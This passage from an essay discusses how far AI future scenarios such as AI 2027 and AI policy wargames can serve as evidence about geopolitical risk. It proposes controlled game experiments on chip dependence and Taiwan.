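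Vivid details make a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. *AI 2027* is one of many branches its writers explored, and they were not especially attached to it. They also used war games in writing it, so agreement between the scenario and the games about theft or the temptation to attack Taiwan is only partly independent evidence. The commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* also asked Kokotajlo's team to publish the rules of its tabletop exercise, which would let outsiders see how far those rules favoured one outcome.

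Stories and games may also affect the risk they describe. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people, including Vice President JD Vance, have read *AI 2027*. Intelligence Rising's designers want it to raise awareness of AI's dangers, and they have seen players change their minds considerably. A policymaker who learns from a game that the runner-up usually attacks might work harder for a treaty, or might decide to attack first.

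Game designers could get much better evidence by changing one thing at a time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take an established method from earlier work on policy games, which is to run a game under different conditions and compare the players' decisions. Half the groups could play with American factories able to make most of the chips American companies need, and half with Taiwan still making nearly all of them. If Chinese teams invaded in 12 of 30 games when Taiwan made nearly all the chips and in four of 30 when it didn't, that would be fair evidence that dependence on Taiwan had made those players more likely to invade. Designers could vary what the Chinese team knows about AGI in the same way. They would learn even more by recruiting players who have worked in the Chinese government or the PLA, although the people who could play Beijing most accurately are the least likely to be free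 to take part.
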